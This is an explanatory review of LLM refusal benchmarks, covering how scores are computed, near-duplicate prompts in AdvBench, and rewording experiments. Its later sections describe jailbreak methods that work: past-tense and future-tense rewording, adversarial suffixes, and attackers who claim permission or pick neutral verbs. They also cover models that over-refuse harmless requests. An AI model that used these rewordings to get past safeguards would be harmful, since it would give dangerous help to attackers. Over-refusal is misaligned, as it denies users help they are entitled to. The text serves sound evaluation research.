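# Rewording harmful requests and the inflation of safety benchmark scores

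## How refusal scores are produced and what could explain a high one

A refusal benchmark tests whether a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, declines harmful requests. Researchers publish a fixed list of requests that a model should decline (a harmful-prompt set), send each one to the model, and report the share it declined. Companies quote these scores when they release a model, and academics use them to compare models and test safety measures.

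A refusal score describes how a model responded to particular sentences. People usually want to know whether the model would refuse the same help to anyone who asked for it, in any words. A researcher can test this by paraphrasing a request, changing its tense, softening its vocabulary, framing it as hypothetical or translating it, while trying to keep its aim the same, and then counting the refusals again. If the count drops, the original score depended on the wording.

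### How models learn to refuse

Models learn to refuse from examples. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the usual recipe as one quantity that training tries to make small:

loss = α · Σ ℓ(harmful request, refusal) + (1 − α) · Σ ℓ(harmless request, helpful answer)

Here ℓ measures how far the model is from producing the desired reply, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the refusals get. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which summarises earlier work, a training mix with about 5% refusal examples is often enough to make a model reply safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

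The formula doesn't mark which part of a harmful request calls for the refusal. The model receives the whole sentence, including any polite opening or innocent activity it mentions. To test whether these other parts matter, Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the harmful content from the training requests and keep everything else, which left harmless questions. A version of Llama 3 without safety training refused 3.6% of these questions. After training on refusals alone (α = 1), it refused all of them, and when the training included harmless examples (α = 0.2), it still refused 71%. The questions closely resembled the training requests and the model was small, so the figures demonstrate a mechanism but are little guide to its size in commercial products.

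Developers also train refusal in different ways. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared training on plain examples, training on examples with written reasoning about safety, and preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour better replies over worse ones. The method changed how the models computed refusals internally, so an explanation that fits one model may not fit another.

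OpenAI has moved away from the plain refuse-or-comply scheme. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe the older scheme as a brittle yes-or-no decision about the prompt. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered one technical question but refused a more explicit request for the same information. For GPT-5, the company based the training reward on the reply instead, multiplying a helpfulness score by a safety score so that an unsafe reply earns nothing however helpful it is. A model trained this way can answer, refuse, or give a general answer that leaves out the dangerous detail, and this third option complicates the scoring.

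### From one request to a percentage

Take the request "How do I pick a lock?" as an example, though it is too harmless to belong in a benchmark. A program sends the sentence to the model as a user's message, and the model writes a reply. The tester has to choose settings for the reply. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), one of the main prompt sets, has the model pick its most probable next word every time, so that the reply is repeatable, and fixes the reply length at 512 tokens, or word pieces. The paper reports that changing the length alone could alter results by up to 30% under an older scoring method.

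Next a judge labels the reply. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, list the kinds in use: human readers, rules that search for set phrases such as "I cannot", purpose-built classifiers, and general language models with written instructions. The definition of a refusal varies too. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, look for a sentence in which the assistant says it can't, won't or may not do the task. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) requires two judges from different model families to agree, and records blocks by the provider's own filter separately. Phrase lists also become outdated as the wording of refusals changes. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, and that by early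 2026 the figure was 0–4%. A judge that searched only for "I'm sorry" would now miss nearly every refusal from such models.

The last step is arithmetic. For N requests x₁ … x_N with replies y₁ … y_N,

refusal rate = (1/N) · Σ r(yᵢ)

harmful-answer rate = (1/N) · Σ h(xᵢ, yᵢ)

where r is 1 if the judge labels the reply a refusal and 0 otherwise, and h is 1 if the judge decides that the reply gives the harmful help requested. Papers often call the harmful-answer rate "attack success rate".

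The refusal rate and the harmful-answer rate need not add up to 100%. Suppose the imaginary benchmark has 100 requests about locks. The model declines 80, gives working instructions for 5, and in the other 15 cases recommends a locksmith, explains in general terms what a lock is, or trails off into nonsense. The refusal rate is then 80% and the harmful-answer rate is 5%. The total can also exceed 100%, because a reply may open with a refusal and then help anyway, and separate judges could count it in both rates.

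So subtracting the refusal rate from 100 can badly overstate the harm. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a reported success against GPT-4 and found that the replies, though not refusals, were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their own measure grades each reply instead of sorting it into two bins:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

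"Refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two terms are ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Souly and colleagues instruct the judge to count a reply with no useful information as a refusal. Mazeika and colleagues instead count a clear attempt at the harmful task against the model, even if the result, such as a piece of code, doesn't work. They want to measure safety training separately from competence, whereas Souly and colleagues want to know what an attacker would gain. Both aims are reasonable, but they can produce different scores for identical replies even when neither judge makes a mistake.

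### Where the prompts come from

Four harmful-prompt sets matter most for what follows.

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, created AdvBench to test an automated way of defeating refusals. The test needed requests that models already declined. Given 388 of the requests in their original wording, GPT-3.5 produced harmful answers 1.8% of the time and GPT-4 8% of the time, while two Claude models and Google's PaLM-2 produced none.

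For HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues had GPT-4 summarize the usage policies of four AI companies, then wrote requests by hand with the summary as a guide. They removed or altered requests that many people might make for innocent reasons. Half of the 400 text requests are short and self-contained; the rest ask for copyrighted text or come with a background passage. Another 110 requests need an image.

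Souly and colleagues built StrongREJECT because they thought earlier sets contained vague, repetitive or unanswerable prompts. JailbreakBench is the smallest of the four, with ten harmful requests in each of ten categories of misuse. Chao and colleagues, who built it, paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic.

| Set | Makers and date | Harmful requests | Authorship | Debt to earlier sets |
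|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Zou and colleagues, July 2023 | 520 in the released set (about 500 in the paper) | A language model, from 50 examples by the researchers | None |
| HarmBench | Mazeika and colleagues, February 2024 | 510, of which 400 are text only | The researchers | 200 modelled on AdvBench and a 2023 competition |
| StrongREJECT | Souly and colleagues, 2024 | 313 | 221 new, the rest collected | 25 from AdvBench, 35 from a collection named DAN, 32 from elsewhere |
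| JailbreakBench | Chao and colleagues, April 2024 | 100 | 55 new, the rest collected | 18 from AdvBench, 27 from HarmBench or the 2023 competition |

The last column means that scores on the four sets are not independent. Any habit of phrasing in AdvBench could have spread to other datasets, and borrowing has become more common. In *SafetyPrompts*, a review of 144 safety datasets, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues found that 34 of the 59 published in 2024 drew wholly or partly on older ones, compared with 10 of 43 the year before. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) count more than 5,700 papers that cite AdvBench, HarmBench or their main derivatives.

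Refusal scores depend on how prompts are selected as well as on where they are borrowed from. Souly and colleagues screened candidate prompts against nine models and kept only those that current models refused. This makes sense for a test of attacks, which needs refusals to overcome, but it means the prompts were chosen because those models refused them in their original wording. If alarming words help to set off refusals, a filter like this will favour requests that contain them. The HarmBench filter probably has a similar effect, because a one-sentence request with no innocent reading usually has to state its purpose explicitly.

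### Two explanations of a high refusal rate

One explanation for a high score is that the model works out what the person wants, recognizes that providing it would be harmful, and refuses for that reason. Mazeika and colleagues describe refusal training as producing models that identify a request as harmful and decline it.

The other explanation is that the model reacts to wording, refusing because the request contains expressions that appeared with refusals in its training. Golchin and Wetter call such expressions triggering cues. Some, such as "steal", are alarming by themselves. Others, such as "without getting caught", are made of ordinary words that are alarming only in combination or in context.

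Both explanations can be partly true of the same model. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, describe a prompt as carrying two signals, its meaning and its surface vocabulary, and training can attach refusal to either. Zhang and colleagues found in eight open models that refusal depends in part on which words a prompt contains, whether or not those words carry the request's meaning. This is good evidence that wording affects refusal, but it doesn't show that meaning has no effect.

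To separate the explanations, one has to vary harm and wording independently. That gives four kinds of request.

| | Alarming wording | Plain wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | Recognition predicts refusal; reaction to wording predicts refusal | Recognition predicts refusal; reaction to wording predicts an answer |
| **Harmless request** | Recognition predicts an answer; reaction to wording predicts refusal | Both predict an answer |

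Kim and Kim's question "How do I blow up a balloon?" belongs in the bottom left cell, and "How do I inflate a balloon?" would go in the bottom right.

Notice that the explanations disagree only in the top right and bottom left. A benchmark made up entirely of harmful requests in alarming wording sits in the top left, where they agree, so no score on it can favour one over the other. A simple model makes the point exact. Let H be 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, let W be 1 for alarming wording and 0 for plain, and suppose that

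log-odds of refusal = a + b·H + c·W

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) fits a regression of this kind to prompts from all four cells. If a model responds only to harm it recognizes, c = 0, and if it responds only to wording, b = 0. In the top left cell, H and W are both 1, so only the sum a + b + c can be estimated from the score. If a = −3, a model with b = 6 and c = 0 refuses about 95% of those requests, and so does a model with b = 0 and c = 6, or one with b = c = 3. When the same harmful requests are worded plainly, the three models refuse 95%, 5% and 50% of them, respectively. Adding harmless, plainly worded requests to the benchmark would make it possible to estimate a, but not to separate b from c.

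Real models show the same ambiguity. Kim and Kim trained seven versions of Llama-3.1-8B on the same harmful requests, changing only how the refusals were written. All seven complied with 2–4% of the requests on AdvBench, but their compliance ranged from 39% to 80% on two sets of harmless questions that sound dangerous. The AdvBench scores alone would not have revealed this difference. Chao and colleagues included their 100 harmless requests for much the same reason, to catch models that refuse by spotting keywords. Those requests don't cover the top right cell, though, and a model that wrongly refuses the balloon question may or may not answer a harmful request worded in plain language.

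The boundaries between the cells are blurry, because some AdvBench requests count as alarming by one standard but not by another. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* takes 120 AdvBench requests that contain no word from the paper's own list of alarming terms. One of its examples of clean wording is "commit insider trading", which Golchin and Wetter give as an example of a triggering phrase.

Alarming words are sometimes evidence of intent, as when someone asks how to do something "without getting caught". Yuan and colleagues describe an OpenAI policy under which the model should refuse when a user states a clear intent to harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed. A model under that policy is meant to be sensitive to those words. Zhang and colleagues treat deleting a phrase like "without getting caught" as a change to the request, whereas Golchin and Wetter treat it as a cue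 that a careful rewrite can neutralise while keeping the malicious intent.

### What "inflation" means

Golchin and Wetter argue that safety scores based on these sets can be inflated. Part of their complaint concerns near-duplicates, which let one refusal count several times over. The claim about wording is that a score overstates how a model treats the same requests in other words. As a quantity,

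inflation = refusal rate in the original wording − refusal rate after rewording

or, using the other measure, the rise in the harmful-answer rate. For the mixed model above, with b = c = 3, it would be about 45 percentage points. The original 95% would still be a correct count of what happened. The error would lie in reading it as a forecast for people who phrase things differently, and Golchin and Wetter think real attackers rarely use such incriminating language.

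The subtraction is fair only if the judge and the number of attempts stay the same and the reworded request is still for the same harmful result. If softening a request has also removed its harmful aim, answering it is not a failure. Even when the comparison is fair, a drop in refusals doesn't prove that the model was reacting only to the wording. Rewording can make harm harder for models and human readers to recognise, so a model that does check for harm may miss it in an unfamiliar form.

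## Audits of the prompt sets: explicit words and near-duplicates

Some possible causes of inflation are visible in the prompts alone, without testing a model. Golchin and Wetter counted recurring words and checked how many requests ask for the same thing in AdvBench and in the 200 short, self-contained requests in HarmBench. They conclude that the sets overuse alarming language, repeat themselves, and look little like what a real attacker would write. The repetition in AdvBench is well established, but the claim about real attackers has much weaker support.

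### The words and phrases that recur

Golchin and Wetter pooled the two sets, converted the text to lower case, and removed punctuation, very common words, and words that only instruct the model, such as "write" and "provide". They drew word clouds, which print frequent items in larger type, for the 40 most common single words, two-word phrases and three-word phrases. "Steal" is prominent among the single words and reappears in "steal sensitive information", "steal confidential information" and "steal personal information". "Commit" reappears in "commit identity theft" and "commit insider trading". "Without", "getting" and "caught" are frequent because they often occur together.

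Golchin and Wetter distinguish inherent triggering cues, such as "steal", from contextual ones, such as "without getting caught". The second phrase is contextual because a child planning a game of hide-and-seek could also use it. They also count "tutorial", "in detail" and "step-by-step instructions" as cues because, they say, these set off safeguards against dangerous information.

That last group is doubtful, because people also ask chatbots for step-by-step instructions on cooking and spreadsheets, so the phrase would probably be common in any list of how-to requests. The word clouds aren't compared with a matching list of harmless requests, which would show which phrases are peculiar to the harmful sets. They also don't give frequencies, so a reader can see that "steal" is common but not whether it occurs in 5% of the prompts or 50%. The 120 AdvBench requests that contain none of the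 alarming words listed in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* make up nearly a quarter of the set, so explicit wording is common there but not universal.

Contextual cues are also the most likely to carry the harmful intent. *GuidedBench* (2025), another set of harmful questions, avoided using keywords such as "illegally" to turn an ordinary question into a forbidden one. It checked whether the answer to each harmful question could also answer an innocent one with little change. "How do I pick a lock without getting caught?" would probably fail that check, because nearly all the evidence of bad intent is in the last three words and most of a good answer would also suit a locksmith's apprentice.

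Blunt requests are also useful in a benchmark as a baseline for measuring how much an attack adds. Mazeika and colleagues send the HarmBench requests unaltered, a baseline they call "direct request", and compare the results with those of attacks that disguise or add to the same requests. They acknowledge that the direct versions often suggest malicious intent. The baseline becomes a problem when someone quotes it alone as a measure of safety. Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, may have a similar weakness. According to *Enhancing Agent Safety Judgment* (2026), many of them still rely on explicit or easily recognised signs of risk.

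### How the duplicate test works

Two prompts can share a few words and still ask for different things, so Golchin and Wetter used a four-step test that measures the similarity of whole requests.

1. A small language model (all-MiniLM-L6-v2) turns each word piece in a prompt into a long list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. The average of these lists is the prompt's embedding. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings.
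2. For every pair of prompts, with embeddings u and v, a program calculates the cosine similarity, cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖). The result is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and around 0 if they have nothing in common. AdvBench's 520 prompts make 134,940 pairs.
3. The researchers choose a threshold. A prompt counts as duplicated if its similarity to at least one other prompt reaches the threshold, and as unique otherwise. They tried thresholds from 0.7 to 0.99.
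4. Duplicated prompts go into groups, and each group then stands for a single request.

Two figures are easy to confuse: the share of prompts that have a near-duplicate, and the number of distinct requests left after near-duplicates are grouped. If ten prompts about lock-picking all match one another, 100% of them have a near-duplicate, but grouping leaves one request.

A cosine similarity of 0.85 means little without a comparison, so Golchin and Wetter ran the same test on GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems. They drew random samples of 520 and 200 problems to match the sizes of the two safety sets. Size matters because a prompt in a larger set is more likely to have a near-duplicate.

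At a similarity threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of the AdvBench prompts have a near-duplicate, and more than 11% have one at 0.99, where the texts are almost exact copies. At 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench is unique, compared with nearly 94% of the maths sample. HarmBench has much less duplication, with 16% of its requests duplicated at 0.85 (32 of 200), compared with 3.5% of the maths problems (7 of 200).

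For their later experiments with models, the researchers used a threshold of 0.9 and kept one prompt at random from each group. This cut AdvBench from 520 prompts to 207 but removed none of HarmBench's 200. They also write that HarmBench needs a threshold of 0.9 to reach 85% uniqueness. Keeping all 200 prompts at that threshold is consistent with this statement only if 0.9 was the next value they tried after 0.85.

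### How far the result depends on the method

Averaging over a whole prompt gives a lot of weight to its opening. "Write a tutorial on how to pick a lock" and "Write a tutorial on how to fit a lock" share eight of their nine words, though only the first might help a burglar. Golchin and Wetter note that overlapping openings can raise all the similarity scores until they are no longer informative, and they chose their embedding model partly to limit this. Repeating the test without the openings, or with a different embedding model, would be a stronger check. The objection applies most to the figures at 0.85 and least to those at 0.99.

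The test can also miss near-duplicates. "Write a tutorial on how to pick a lock" and "My key is missing, so which tools would open the door?" have much the same aim but share hardly any words, so they might well fall below the threshold. The number of requests left also depends on the rule for forming groups, because prompt A can match B and B can match C without A matching C.

People who read the AdvBench prompts also found them repetitive. *SmoothLLM* (2023), a paper about defending models against attacks, lists 24 of the 520 prompts as having almost exactly the same topic, instructions for building a bomb. Souly and colleagues give the same count. The count involves some judgement, because at least one prompt on the list is about using a bomb rather than making one. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), an interview study of people who test models for weaknesses, one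 participant complained that many AdvBench prompts differed only superficially.

Mazeika and colleagues checked the whole set using manual and automated methods and counted only 58 distinct harmful behaviours. They were promoting a new benchmark, which gave them a reason to find fault with older ones, but two of them, Andy Zou and Zifan Wang, had also helped to create AdvBench. Their figure is far below 207 because they merged requests with the same underlying aim, however differently worded, whereas an embedding threshold of 0.9 merges only requests that also read alike.

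The way AdvBench was made may explain much of the repetition. Zou and colleagues had an uncensored language model write ten new requests at a time, showing it five examples drawn at random from the 50 they had written themselves. Because the model saw only those examples, it could not check for repeats of requests from earlier rounds, and it was likely to copy the examples' phrasing.

The comparison with maths problems is less persuasive than the human counts. Golchin and Wetter call the comparison lenient, because nobody expects school maths problems to be as varied or as carefully made as real attacks. But *DiffuGuard* (2025), which tests models on the same maths problems, describes them as "linguistically diverse". The problems also involve different people and objects, so an embedding model can give two of them a low similarity score even when they need the same calculation. One-sentence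 commands that open with the same few words are bound to score as more similar.

HarmBench makes a fairer comparison because it contains the same kind of short harmful request. Removing near-duplicates at a threshold of 0.9 eliminated none of its prompts but 60% of AdvBench's. AdvBench's greater length explains little of this difference, since going from 200 maths problems to 520 raised the duplicated share at 0.85 only from 3.5% to about 6%. For later sets, Souly and colleagues verified that their prompts were distinct, and Chao and colleagues required every behaviour in JailbreakBench to be unique. Among the four main sets, heavy duplication therefore seems to be a problem specific to AdvBench.

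The exact percentages deserve more caution than the general finding. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) records what went wrong in its researchers' own audit of five other safety benchmarks and describes five kinds of failure that cannot be detected from the published numbers. The paper is a case study and makes no claim about how common such failures are, but it is still a reason to repeat the AdvBench count with other settings.

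### What repetition does to a score

Duplicates can make safety evaluations too optimistic or too pessimistic, depending on which requests are repeated. Golchin and Wetter argue that duplicates make the results too optimistic.

Near-duplicate prompts can raise or lower a model's refusal rate on a benchmark. In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 prompts, 60 are versions of one request about locks and the other 40 are all different. If a model refuses all 60 versions and 30 of the other prompts, its raw refusal rate is 90%, but counting each distinct request once gives 31 refusals out of 41, or 76%. If the model instead answers all 60 versions and still refuses 30 of the others, the raw rate falls to 30%, while counting each request once gives 30 out of 41, or 73%.

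In general, if group g contains n_g prompts and the model refuses a share r_g of them,

raw rate − rate with each group counted once = Cov(n_g, r_g) / n̄

where n̄ is the average group size and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when large groups tend to have high refusal rates. Repetition inflates a score only in that case. It is a plausible guess for AdvBench, whose best-known cluster concerns bombs, a subject that safety training is unlikely to neglect.

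Duplicates can't have inflated the safety scores of recent models by much. When Golchin and Wetter sent the 207 remaining AdvBench requests to ten models in their original wording, an average of 3.86% received harmful answers. Even if the full set had produced no harmful answers, the duplicates would have lowered the harmful-answer rate by less than four percentage points. A bigger gap between the score and real behaviour would need another cause, such as the wording of the requests.

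Repetition does more damage to precision. For n independent prompts and a refusal rate p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which measures how much a score typically varies by chance with the selection of prompts. At a refusal rate of 96%, the different counts of AdvBench prompts give the following standard errors.

| How to count AdvBench | Requests | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt | 520 | 0.9 points |
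| One per group at a similarity of 0.9 | 207 | 1.4 points |
| One per underlying behaviour | 58 | 2.6 points |

The lower rows assume that a model treats all the prompts in a group alike. If it refuses some versions of a request and answers others, the extra versions add information, and the true figure is somewhere in between. Mazeika and colleagues also note that different phrasings of one request can be highly informative, but they prefer to leave rephrasing to the attacks and keep the benchmark for distinct behaviours. AdvBench's near-duplicates are a poor substitute for a deliberate rewording test because they tend to keep the same alarming words.

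Small samples would be a concern even without duplicates. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) give the example of an attack that succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 42% to 58%, and they observe that safety papers rarely report such intervals. In many papers, researchers also use only part of a set, sometimes as few as 40 prompts, and often don't explain how they chose them. Golchin and Wetter point out that several prompts in such a subset may come from one group of near-duplicates, so a request that a method happens to handle well can dominate the result.

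Near-duplicates can also leak from training into testing. Beyer and colleagues report that a model trained to resist attacks on a particular prompt set looks more robust when the test uses the same set or a similar one. Splitting AdvBench at random would not prevent this, because one version of a request could end up in the training half and its near-duplicate in the test half, which would usually raise the score.

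Benchmark designers still have to decide how much each topic should count after they remove duplicates. Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, used embeddings to cluster the prompts of five newer benchmarks and found six main categories of harm with very uneven coverage. One benchmark concentrates on privacy and another emphasises self-harm. A model that is careful about privacy but careless about self-harm would get quite different scores on the two, even if neither contained duplicates.

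### Whether people with harmful aims avoid explicit language

Golchin and Wetter's complaint about realism assumes that even minimally skilled attackers rarely use such overt language, because it easily triggers safety mechanisms. They draw on older security research, which describes attacks as carefully made, different from everyday use, and meant to hide their purpose. Chat logs would be better evidence than benchmarks of whether this fits people who misuse chatbots. Röttger and colleagues found that very few of the 144 safety datasets they reviewed contain natural conversations with a model. About half of the datasets were handwritten, but mostly by the researchers who published them.

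The largest study of real logs gives little support to the premise that real harmful requests are elaborately crafted. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, collected more than 2.2 million conversations from public chatbots and from communities that try to break them, including two hacking events. They used an automatic classifier to score the text for toxicity and treated about 110,000 conversations with toxic user messages as attempts to get harmful output. They then compared a sample of these with ordinary conversations on measures such as vocabulary, predictability and readability, and found that nearly all the differences were negligible. Successful attempts were slightly longer and used a slightly less varied vocabulary.

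The method can't detect the people Golchin and Wetter have in mind, because a politely worded request for something dangerous would get a low toxicity score and the study would count it as an ordinary conversation. The results show that many users are blunt, but they can't be used to estimate how many are discreet. A toxic message also isn't necessarily a request for dangerous help.

Discreet requests appear in other logs too. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that detectors trained on existing toxicity data, much of it from social media, performed poorly on real questions to a chatbot, where the problems were often more subtle. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) gathered tactics from user chats, including indirect or coded references to harmful content. But real misuse can also be repetitive. In *WildChat* (2024), a collection of a million ChatGPT conversations, many of the prompts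 meant to defeat safeguards are exact copies of texts circulating online. A benchmark with many near-duplicates might therefore resemble real traffic in its repetition, though AdvBench's repeats come from a language model's tendency to produce similar text, and nobody chose them to match what users send.

The most direct evidence about criminals comes from *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026 by the security research group Cisco Talos. It examines records of prompts that hackers had accidentally left exposed online. Most of the hackers simply claimed to have permission for what they were doing, and the models often accepted this. Some stated their aims openly, and Talos found no sophisticated disguises. One group, which fits Golchin and Wetter's description well, deliberately chose neutral verbs over openly malicious ones and had considerable success. The records cover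 only hacking, and they come from people careless enough to expose them, who may also be careless about wording.

A request that claims permission resembles what an honest professional would write, rather than an incriminating request or a carefully disguised one. In Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), Nick Biasini of Talos says that the models are in a difficult position because they also have to support people who look for security flaws for a living. AdvBench and HarmBench include almost no requests that claim permission. Most of their prompts are short, state a harmful aim and give no excuse for it. The sets are therefore unrepresentative, though more because many attackers offer a reason than because real attackers never speak plainly. Nobody has yet measured how often people with harmful aims use each style. Beyer and colleagues suggest building future test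 sets from real conversations in which users sought harmful information, which would at least replace guesses about wording with examples.

Even a perfect audit can't show why a model refuses, because a prompt set can be full of alarming words without those words causing the refusals. To test whether they do, researchers have to reword the prompts and give them to the model again.

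## Experiments with tense and hypothetical questions

*Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) reports the best-known rewording experiment, which turned harmful commands into questions about how people had done the same things in the past. For example, "Write a guide to picking a lock" would become "How did people pick locks?" GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, gave harmful answers to 1% of the requests in their original wording and to 88% after rewording. The models tested are old now, but later work on tense still borrows the experiment's design.

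### The past-tense study

Andriushchenko and Flammarion had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword each of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench up to 20 times, using three worked examples. Both the rewording model and the model under test ran at a setting that varies their output, so each attempt could produce a new question and a new reply. GPT-4 judged every reply against the original request, and one harmful reply for any request counted as a success. The researchers left out known tricks, such as telling the model to begin with "Sure", because they wanted to expose a gap in refusal training rather than build the strongest possible attack.

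The table gives the share of requests that received at least one answer GPT-4 judged harmful. It includes results from a second version of the experiment, in which the questions were about the future.

| Model | Original wording | Past tense, 20 attempts | Future tense, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
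| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6% | 82% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 42% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |

The paper doesn't state how many times the researchers sent each request in its original wording, though the phrase "a direct request" suggests once. If so, the 1% and the 88% come from unequal numbers of tries, and the fairer comparison for GPT-4o is between 1% and 57%, its rate after one rewording. About 56 percentage points of the rise would then come from the rewording and the other 31 from repeated attempts. Two other judges also gave lower totals for GPT-4o, 65% and 73%, but the effect is very large even on the most cautious of these readings.

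Some of the differences between models are less informative than they look. Llama-3 8B did best, but it was the only model run with a system prompt urging it to avoid harmful content. R2D2 did worst, but it also had the weakest baseline. Still, its developers had trained it specifically to withstand the computer-generated strings of characters that Zou and colleagues used to defeat refusals, and that training gave it no visible protection against an ordinary question about the past.

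GPT-4o had a similar weakness. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests, strings of that kind succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of requests to GPT-4o. Under the same judge, past-tense questions succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% of requests to GPT-4o, so the newer model was much more resistant to the older attack but somewhat more vulnerable to a change of tense.

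### How much of the effect is due to tense

Questions about the future were less effective for every model, and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet they hardly worked. Andriushchenko and Flammarion offer two hypotheses. Training sets may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, so the models would have seen more refusals of that form. Or the models may treat a question about the future as more dangerous than one about history, which would involve some judgement, however poor, about what the answer is for. The experiment can't show which is right without information about the training data.

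The paper doesn't show exactly how the future-tense questions were made. Under the heading for the future-tense instruction, its appendix prints the past-tense one again. This is probably a copying error, since the same instruction could hardly have produced both 53% and 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

A bigger problem is that the rewordings changed more than tense. They also turned commands to the model into questions about what unnamed people did or will do. Past-tense questions raised the rate for GPT-4o by 87 points and future-tense questions raised it by 60, so most of the rise doesn't depend on the past tense. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rises were 53 points and 5 points, so the past tense does seem to be essential for that model.

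*Mood Matters* (2026) uses a design that can separate the effects of these changes. It takes the same 100 harmful requests and JailbreakBench's 100 harmless ones, and uses a language model to write seven versions of each. The versions vary in whether the sentence is a command or a question, past or present, and active or passive. Including the harmless requests is a considerable improvement, because a model that refuses fewer harmful questions than commands may just refuse fewer questions of any kind.

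### Models that reason before answering

OpenAI's o1 models were early examples of systems that write out a chain of reasoning before they reply, and OpenAI had trained that reasoning on its usage policies. They did little better than GPT-4o; o1-mini gave harmful answers to 84% of requests and o1-preview to 78%. A separate filter, which blocks suspicious requests before the model answers, stopped on average 78% of the present-tense requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones.

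In the successful attempts, the summary of the model's reasoning typically included a remark that the request might be harmful, but the model answered anyway because the question was about history. This looks more like a bad decision about a danger the model had detected than a failure to detect it, which is some evidence against the idea that refusals depend only on alarming words. However, a written summary need not reflect how the model reached its answer.

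The high rates for o1 also overstate the harm because, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out, many of the replies would have been of limited use to an attacker. For instance, when asked for a harmful article, the model might give general information about how such articles are written. They conclude that reasoning made the answers less informative but didn't make refusals much more common.

### Teaching a model to refuse questions about the past

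If models answer past-tense requests because their refusal training lacks past-tense examples, adding some should help. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 harmful JailbreakBench requests, each paired with a short refusal. They mixed in different amounts of ordinary conversation to keep the model from refusing everything. They then tested it on the other 50 harmful requests and measured over-refusal on the benchmark's 100 harmless requests.

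| Refusals in the training mix | Harmful-answer rate, past tense | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The top row seems to cover all 100 requests, because another judge's figure for the same model is 47%, and 50 requests can only give even percentages. This makes the before-and-after comparison slightly uneven, but not enough to explain a drop from 74% to zero.

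The retrained model may have learned to recognise harm in the past tense or only to refuse past-tense questions. The results fit both explanations equally well, because every past-tense rewording in the training mix was paired with a refusal. Distinguishing between them would require asking the model harmless questions in the same form, such as how people picked locks in ancient Rome. The harmless JailbreakBench requests don't test this because they are commands.

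A rule about tense can't fully explain the results either, since over-refusal of those harmless commands rose from 3% to 22% with the 5% mix. The extra training seems to have made the model more likely to refuse in general, at least on sensitive topics. Better recognition of harm should not have increased refusals of harmless requests. The 2% mix came closest to that result, cutting harmful answers by 50 percentage points while raising over-refusal by three, but the model still answered nearly a quarter of the harmful requests.

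The remedy worked less well on other models. In *ASGuard*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) repeated two of the training mixes on four small open models. They used the same JailbreakBench requests, with 20 rewordings of each, and GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Model | Harmful answers, past tense: before / 5% mix / 30% mix | Over-refusal: before / 5% mix / 30% mix |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% / 21% / 3% | 29% / 51% / 80% |
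| Qwen2.5-7B | 51% / 47% / 0% | 13% / 39% / 99% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38% / 0% / 0% | 71% / 89% / 95% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 28% / 21% / 8% | 44% / 58% / 92% |

Only Gemma reached zero with the 5% mix, and it lost much of its general knowledge, falling from 72% to 43% on a standard exam-style test. Qwen hardly improved until the mix contained 30% refusals, and then it also refused almost every harmless prompt. The harmless prompts were chosen to be difficult, so the over-refusal rates can't be compared directly with those in the GPT-3.5 experiment, but over-refusal rose in both. A model that refuses 99% of such prompts doesn't seem to have learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

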